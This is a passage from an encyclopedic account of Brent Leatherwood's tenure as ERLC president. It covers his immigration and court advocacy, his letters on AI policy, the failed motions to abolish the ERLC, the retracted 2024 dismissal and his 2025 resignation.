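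The charge of amnesty doesn't apply to refugees, because the government vets and approves them before they travel and they have no violation to forgive. It has more force against the Table's published principles, which include a path to legal status or citizenship for people in the country illegally. Many conservatives consider any such path an amnesty because it lets people keep what they gained by breaking the law and encourages others to do the same. In a 2011 resolution that Leatherwood cited, Southern Baptist messengers supported a path to legal status with "restitutionary measures" and stated that they were not endorsing amnesty. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "amnesty" means only a free pardon or also includes letting someone stay after a penalty.

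Leatherwood argued for the "Dreamers", immigrants who came to the United States as children. He and Daniel wrote that the Dreamers "broke no law" and quoted Trump's recent remark that "we have to do something" about them. The quotation was shrewd because most of Leatherwood's critics supported Trump, but Congress passed no law for the Dreamers while Leatherwood was president of the ERLC. Trump suspended refugee admissions on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

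### Work with wide Southern Baptist support

The ERLC had more success in court, on subjects that divided Southern Baptists much less. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, it joined Tennessee Baptists in a brief defending the state's ban on puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for minors' gender transitions. The challengers called the ban sex discrimination. Leatherwood and Daniel answered that Tennessee was regulating treatments "by their purpose not by who receives them". The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 on similar reasoning, finding that its distinctions were based on age and medical use.

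Nine days later the court upheld a Texas law that requires a website to verify its users' ages if at least a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The pornography industry's trade group had argued that the law burdened adults' right to view lawful material. The ERLC and two Texas Baptist conventions had filed a brief supporting the state.

When Leatherwood resigned, the ERLC said its briefs had "resulted in wins for the protection of children" (quoted in Foust, 2025, *ERLC President Brent Leathwood Resigns Following Years of SBC Division*). The ERLC was on the winning side in both cases, but many other groups also filed briefs, and there is no evidence that its arguments changed a justice's vote. The ERLC also took credit for helping secure a provision in the 2025 defense bill that stopped the military's health insurance from covering gender transitions for minors.

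After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the ERLC sponsored the Evangelical Statement in Support of Israel, whose signers condemned the attack and affirmed Israel's right to respond with force. Leatherwood also pressed the State Department to put Nigeria on its list of the worst violators of religious liberty, citing the killing of hundreds of Christians there each year. Trump announced the designation in October 2025, three months after Leatherwood left.

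At an ERLC luncheon in June 2024, former vice president Mike Pence said the first Trump administration could not have advanced certain anti-abortion and religious liberty measures without Leatherwood's help, according to Christianity Today's *ERLC Retracts Announcement Firing President Brent Leatherwood* (2024). Pence was speaking as a guest of the ERLC, and Leatherwood was on Moore's staff during that administration, but the praise suggests that Leatherwood kept his access to the White House while Moore was out of favor there.

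### Artificial intelligence

Leatherwood's own record on artificial intelligence (AI) is limited, consisting mainly of two letters, a few remarks and one item in the 2025 agenda. The ERLC's work on the subject began before his presidency, with a 2019 statement of principles for evangelicals. Its specialist was Jason Thacker, a staff researcher in technology ethics, who described AI as both one of the greatest opportunities for human flourishing and "one of the greatest threats to human dignity that we'll ever face".

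In his first letter, sent in November 2021 while he was acting president, Leatherwood asked President Biden to put faith leaders, "including an evangelical representative", on the federal bodies then shaping AI policy, according to ChurchLeaders' *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence*.

In June 2023, Southern Baptist Convention messengers passed what Leatherwood called the first resolution on AI by any denomination, and he made it the basis of the ERLC's advocacy. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* grounds human worth in God's image rather than in ability, so people would lose no dignity if a machine surpassed them at some tasks. Messengers asked government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", but they did not propose any specific rules.

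That summer Leatherwood sent members of Congress a book on digital technology by an ERLC research fellow. In the covering letter, Leatherwood (2023) wrote that the resolution called on policymakers to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies", but in the resolution that sentence begins with "We" and commits Southern Baptists themselves. He endorsed no bill in the letter. The 2025 agenda included a promise to support "any policies" consistent with human dignity and the common good, also without naming any.

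In June 2025, other religious leaders in the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) urged congressional leaders to reject a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The signers of their letter included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals but nobody from the ERLC. The ERLC published its 39-page guide to AI for churches that September, after Leatherwood had resigned.

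## The votes to abolish the ERLC, the retracted dismissal and the resignation

Southern Baptists who objected to these positions had no direct way to remove Leatherwood. In 2024 Michael Borghese, a messenger from Texas, moved to request his resignation, but convention officials ruled the motion out of order because it instructed an employee of an SBC institution. Motions about an institution's internal operations go to its trustees. Messengers could, however, vote on proposals to abolish the ERLC itself.

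Under the Southern Baptist Convention's Bylaw 25, an institution closes only if a simple majority votes to abolish it at two successive annual meetings. Baptist Standard's *Messenger motions deal with ERLC, censure, other issues* (2024) incorrectly gave the threshold as two-thirds. No motion to abolish the ERLC passed while Leatherwood led it.

| Year | Moved by | Proposal | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
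| 2022 | Joshua Scruggs, North Carolina | Abolish the ERLC | Show of hands | Failed |
| 2023 | Bill Ascol, Oklahoma | Spend the ERLC's budget on abuse reform | No vote | Ruled out of order |
| 2024 | Tom Ascol, Florida | Abolish the ERLC | Raised ballots, not counted | Failed, with about a quarter in favor |
| 2025 | Willy Rice, Florida | Abolish the ERLC | Counted paper ballots | Failed, 2,819 to 3,744 |

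### The motions of 2022 to 2024

Scruggs told the 2022 meeting that Southern Baptists had given the ERLC an assignment that "inevitably will cause significant division". According to *Messengers overwhelmingly affirm necessity of ERLC* (Porter, 2022), his examples were a 2016 court brief for a Muslim group and Leatherwood's signature, a month before the meeting, on the open letter against prosecuting women for abortion. Another president could have decided both differently, so the examples did not show that division was inevitable, and they made a better case for changing the ERLC's policies than for closing it.

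Leatherwood, still acting president, answered that leaving the public square at such a time would be "to turn our back on the gospel", Baptist & Reflector (2022) reported. His answer assumed that Southern Baptists could not engage in politics without the ERLC, which was the point in dispute. Richard Land, the former ERLC president, made a more practical argument. He expected the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which would send the abortion fight to all 50 state legislatures, and he could not imagine a worse moment to give up the ERLC. The court overturned *Roe* nine days after the vote.

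Messengers did not vote on abolishing the ERLC in 2023. Bill Ascol's motion would have moved the ERLC's budget for that year to the abuse reform task force, and the Biblical Recorder listed it among the motions ruled out of order. Christianity Today's *SBC Proposals to Abolish ERLC, Amend Constitution Don’t Pass* (2025) counted four straight years of challenges to the ERLC, a total that is correct only if it includes this motion.

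In June 2024 Tom Ascol, the Florida pastor who had called for Leatherwood's dismissal two years earlier, made a motion to abolish the ERLC, which he said had grown "increasingly distant from the values and concerns" of the churches paying for it. The motion failed, with support that Baptist Standard estimated at a quarter of the vote, but earlier attempts had failed by bigger margins. Another messenger wanted to give all of the ERLC's Cooperative Program money to the SBC's overseas mission board, and the meeting referred that proposal to the SBC's Executive Committee. The ERLC received just over $3 million a year from the program, or 1.6 percent of what the SBC distributed nationally.

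### The retracted dismissal of July 2024

On July 21, 2024, less than six weeks after Ascol's motion failed, President Biden ended his campaign for re-election. Leatherwood told Baptist Press, the SBC's news service, that this was "the right decision for our nation" and that "to walk away from power is a selfless act", whatever "some partisans" might say. According to The Christian Post's *Former ERLC chair who tried to remove Brent Leatherwood from presidency*, he also repeated that both parties should oppose abortion and support traditional marriage.

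Many conservatives were angry. Megan Basham, a conservative writer, accused Leatherwood of mirroring "the talking points of the dishonest media and Democrat party". Joe Godfrey, an ERLC trustee from Alabama, wrote to him that pastors and church leaders had found the comments inappropriate and partisan. The critics had a point about the word "selfless", because Biden had spent weeks resisting pressure from his own party to withdraw. Leatherwood could have welcomed the decision without praising the motive.

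Baptist News Global reported that on Monday Kevin Smith, a Florida pastor who chaired the ERLC's trustees, asked Leatherwood to resign, and that Leatherwood refused. According to Rash (2024), in *UPDATED*, the ERLC emailed reporters a little after 6:30 p.m. Central time to say that its executive committee had removed Leatherwood "in accordance with our bylaws". The ERLC gave no reason in the email and deferred further details to the trustees' September meeting.

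The committee's other members learned of the decision from that email. They later said the staff who sent it believed they were acting on the board's authority. Baptist News Global's sources said Smith had forced the ERLC's press secretary to issue it. Both accounts may be true, since an employee would normally assume that the board's chairman could give such an order.

Early on Tuesday the committee retracted the announcement, stating that there had been no "authorized meeting, vote, or action" and that Leatherwood was still president. Smith resigned as chairman, then left the board, and apologized for "a consequential procedural mistake". The trustees met by video that day. In the evening the committee issued a longer statement, which Porter (2024) published in full in *ERLC executive committee releases statement on leadership confusion*. The committee objected to the word "reinstatement"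 because, in its view, Leatherwood "was never terminated".

Smith said that "multiple conversations" with committee members had convinced him of "a consensus to remove Brent Leatherwood", and that he had acted "in good faith but without a formal vote". His full statement is in Baptist Press' *Smith resigns from ERLC board, issues apology for removal of Leatherwood*. He lacked the authority to act alone, because the bylaws, as quoted in Christianity Today's *ERLC President Brent Leatherwood Fired With No Explanation*, give the power to "remove any officer" to the executive committee, not its chairman.

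It is less clear whether Smith had the votes. The committee had five members, including Smith, so he needed two of the other four for a majority. The committee said it had not approved the dismissal, but it did not say what its members had told Smith in private. Smith wrote that the committee did not wish to proceed "at this time", which suggests he thought some members had changed their minds. But Baptist News Global reported that he had not consulted every member. If so, he could not have known that there was a consensus.

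Given the timing, the remark about Biden probably prompted the dismissal, but Smith never gave his reasons in public, and he may have begun talking to committee members before that weekend. The committee did not mention Biden in its evening statement. It referred to the discontent behind Ascol's motion, which it did not consider grounds for dismissal, and rejected any suggestion of moral failing by Leatherwood.

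Christianity Today could find only one other dismissal of this kind in the SBC in recent memory, in 2018, when a seminary's trustees removed their president after a 13-hour meeting. The ERLC's board later gave Leatherwood a strong vote of confidence but cautioned against stirring up unnecessary controversy, according to the Associated Press article *Southern Baptist policy head resigns after 4 years of navigating internal conflicts*.

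### Whom the ERLC speaks for

Critics of Leatherwood's remark about Biden objected that he had spoken for Southern Baptists on a matter they had never considered. In *A Roadmap for Reforming the ERLC*, David Mitzenmacher extended that complaint to the ERLC's work in general. Mitzenmacher was a pastor at Ascol's church, but he wanted to reform the ERLC rather than close it. Its written assignment is to represent Southern Baptists "in communicating" their moral positions. He took this to mean that the ERLC should argue for what messengers had adopted, without adding to it or softening it.

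He thought the ERLC had both gone beyond the messengers' resolutions and failed to act on them. In 2022 messengers affirmed Ukraine's right to defend itself, but they had not requested the additional $61 billion in aid that the ERLC urged Congress to send in 2024. The ERLC also did not campaign for the messengers' 2021 resolution that the law should punish abortion the same as murder.

Leatherwood accepted part of this theory. At the 2025 meeting, ERLC trustee Jon Whitehead asked him how Southern Baptists could be sure the office would promote only what their churches wanted. Leatherwood replied that it used a "decision-making matrix", which required an issue to be rooted in Scripture, reflect the Baptist Faith and Message (the SBC's statement of faith) and respond to messengers' resolutions. His praise of Biden is hard to defend by the third test, but his advocacy for refugees is easier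 to defend because messengers had called for humane treatment of immigrants two years earlier.

Resolutions are an imperfect guide, however, because each records only what a majority in one hall supported on one day. Mitzenmacher did not treat them all as instructions, and he doubted that a 2014 resolution against payday lending justified making the issue a priority in 2025. He suggested that the ERLC poll churches on new issues, and he welcomed a survey of priorities that it had sent out early that year.

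Polls would help with lobbying, but the ERLC's assignment also includes advising churches on ethics, which sometimes requires telling people what they do not already think. Mitzenmacher replied that the ERLC should equip churches without steering them. He pointed to its articles and podcasts urging Christians to take COVID-19 vaccines. He argued that a religious liberty office should have offered sample letters to members who wanted an exemption from their employer's mandate.

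The Center for Baptist Leadership, a conservative group within the SBC, backed Leatherwood's removal in July 2024. It also accused him of failing to represent Southern Baptists' interests and offered itself as "a better Baptist voice in the public square". But messengers do not elect its leaders, so it had less claim than the ERLC to speak for the denomination. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma and a Southern Baptist, was more sympathetic, saying Leatherwood had the "very challenging task" of having "to speak for us without speaking for us".

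### Whether Southern Baptists need the office

Albert Mohler, president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, thought the task might be too risky to attempt. On a podcast in April 2025, he said he had "grave doubts about the utility of the ERLC", although he would not lead any effort to abolish or defund it. He added that he loved Leatherwood and that his concern was "not all about him as president". *Mohler questions ERLC’s ‘utility,’ draws pushback from Commission’s defenders* (Roach, 2025) noted that it was unusual for the head of one SBC institution to question another in public.

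Mohler gave two reasons. He thought a hierarchical body such as the Catholic Church could sensibly keep an official representative in Washington, but he called it "a risky proposition" for self-governing churches to have one institution represent them on the most divisive issues. He also said that commissions differed from the SBC's boards and seminaries, and that the SBC had closed most of its commissions because churches, state conventions and other institutions had taken over their work.

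The second reason is weaker. Roach pointed out that Mohler did not explain the distinction and that the SBC's constitution appears to give commissions and boards equal status. The SBC closed several commissions in the late 1990s, on the advice of a committee that included Mohler, but their closure does not show that anyone else could do the ERLC's job.

His first reason is more serious because the ERLC's claim to represent all Southern Baptists gives it influence with lawmakers but also offends those who disagree with it. Mitzenmacher observed that lawmakers can dismiss a single church but will find it harder to ignore the largest Protestant body in the country. Mohler, as a seminary president with a popular podcast, could comment on politics without committing anyone else, but he couldn't tell Congress that he was presenting the denomination's position.

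Leatherwood answered Mohler by listing the ERLC's current work, including its campaigns to defund Planned Parenthood and ban pornography. Scott Foshie, the new chairman of the trustees, said the office was listening to pastors and state convention leaders. Neither reply addressed the risk Mohler had described.

### The count of June 2025

Ten former SBC presidents tried to prevent another motion with an open letter on May 22, which Baptist & Reflector's *Former SBC Presidents Unite to Save ERLC from ‘Sledgehammer’* reprinted. The ten included both supporters and vocal critics of the ERLC. They urged Southern Baptists who wanted reform to elect suitable presidents and work through the trustees, as conservatives had done when they took control of the denomination in the late twentieth century. "A sledgehammer is not the tool for adjusting a mirror", they wrote. Jack Graham, another former SBC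 president and the Texas pastor who had withheld his church's money in 2017, called for defunding the ERLC.

In Dallas on June 11, Willy Rice, a pastor in Clearwater, Florida, said of his motion to abolish the ERLC, "This is how we save it". He argued that the two-vote rule would give the office a year to listen to churches, reform itself and return with a renewed mission. The former presidents had already rejected this use of the rule in their letter, calling motions to abolish "governing actions" rather than "symbolic gestures".

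Rice also said that "outside progressive advocacy groups" had supported the ERLC financially, but he did not name them. The Center for Baptist Leadership had alleged that George Soros's Open Society Foundations funded a group that helped create the Evangelical Immigration Table. The ERLC replied that it had never taken money from Soros or related entities and had no financial ties to the Table, according to The Baptist Paper's *Southern Baptists defeat motion to abolish the ERLC* (2025). That denial does not contradict the Center's allegation, which was about funding for a group that helped create the Table. But the allegation does not establish Rice's claim of financial support, because an organization can belong to a coalition without being paid by its backers.

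Land again spoke for the ERLC and again based his case on timing. He said Southern Baptists had more opportunity to influence policy than at any time in his life because the president and Congress were sympathetic. Leatherwood had asked for support in a video filmed on the Capitol lawn, and pamphlets on the hall's chairs showed him with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. "This is not my entity but yours", Leatherwood told the messengers.

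*Three major motions defeated at #SBC25* (Rash, 2025) reports that messengers cast 6,581 ballots: 3,744 to keep the ERLC (56.89 percent), 2,819 to abolish it (42.84 percent) and 18 that officials disallowed. Without the disallowed ballots, the result was 57.05 to 42.95 percent. If 463 people had switched sides, the motion would have passed its first vote. Some reports, including Foust's, described the vote as one to "defund" the ERLC, but Rice's motion was to abolish it.

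This was the first exact count of opposition to the ERLC, but it did not measure how many Southern Baptists wanted the office closed. Anyone who accepted Rice's reasoning could vote to abolish it in the hope of saving it, and some critics who preferred a slower method voted to keep it. The electorate was also small. More than 10,000 messengers attended the meeting, and about a third did not vote on the motion. Even so, support for abolition had risen from roughly a quarter to more than two-fifths in a year.

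### Resignation and succession

Leatherwood resigned on July 31, 2025, seven weeks after the vote, and the trustees accepted his resignation at a special meeting in Nashville. He gave no specific reason, saying only that after nearly four years it was "time to close this chapter of my life". Christianity Today reported that many ERLC supporters had left Dallas expecting changes, probably starting with its leadership. That makes the vote a likely factor, but there is no public evidence that the board asked him to resign.

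Leatherwood and the trustees described his presidency differently. The trustees' list of achievements, reported in Chandler's *Leatherwood Resigns ERLC Post, Miles Mullin Named Acting President* (2025), included the ultrasound machines, the Supreme Court briefs, the defunding of Planned Parenthood and trips that took pastors to Capitol Hill. It left out guns and immigration, which Leatherwood mentioned in his own statement. He praised the ERLC for "supporting concrete steps" against mass shootings and for seeking immigration reforms that would secure the border and "offer refuge for those fleeing persecution" (ChurchLeaders, *Brent Leatherwood Resigns as ERLC President*, 2025).

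His departure reopened the question of whether a policy expert should hold the post. Andrew Hébert, the Texas pastor who wanted a successor able to deal with churches, took the recent votes as a sign that "trust has been breached and must be rebuilt". Lankford had praised Leatherwood's work in Washington that June ("He's everywhere"), as Mike Pence had a year earlier. Their praise is good evidence that he was effective there, but Hébert's complaint was about the churches. Heather Sells, a trustee, thought Leatherwood had also done well with the churches and said he had worked "tirelessly" to engage them.

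Griffin Gulledge, a Georgia pastor, said many people wondered whether anyone could withstand "the daily brunt of well-funded antagonists". The trustees first made Miles Mullin, Leatherwood's chief of staff and a church historian, acting president. Gary Hollingsworth became interim president in September 2025. Evan Lenow, a professor at Mississippi College, took office as permanent president on June 1, 2026. With Lenow, the trustees returned to a president with an academic background, like Land and Moore. When Leatherwood left, he said he would "render service where the Lord is calling me next", but neither he nor reports of his resignation named a new employer.

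Messengers did not vote on whether to abolish the ERLC at the 2026 meeting in Orlando. Only one of their motions was scheduled for a vote, a constitutional amendment from Mohler on women serving as pastors, according to the Southern Baptist Texan's *SBC26* (2026). Because Rice's motion had failed, any new attempt to abolish the ERLC would again need majorities at two successive meetings.

Rice won the SBC presidency in Orlando on June 9 with 57.56 percent of the vote, against 42.16 percent for Josh Powell, a South Carolina pastor. Wingfield (2026), in *Conservative reformers win SBC presidency*, called Rice the first reform candidate in 35 years to defeat an institutional one. As president, Rice appoints the committee that starts the process of choosing trustees, including the ERLC's. In 2025, the ten former presidents had recommended reform through this process as the alternative to abolishing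 the ERLC.
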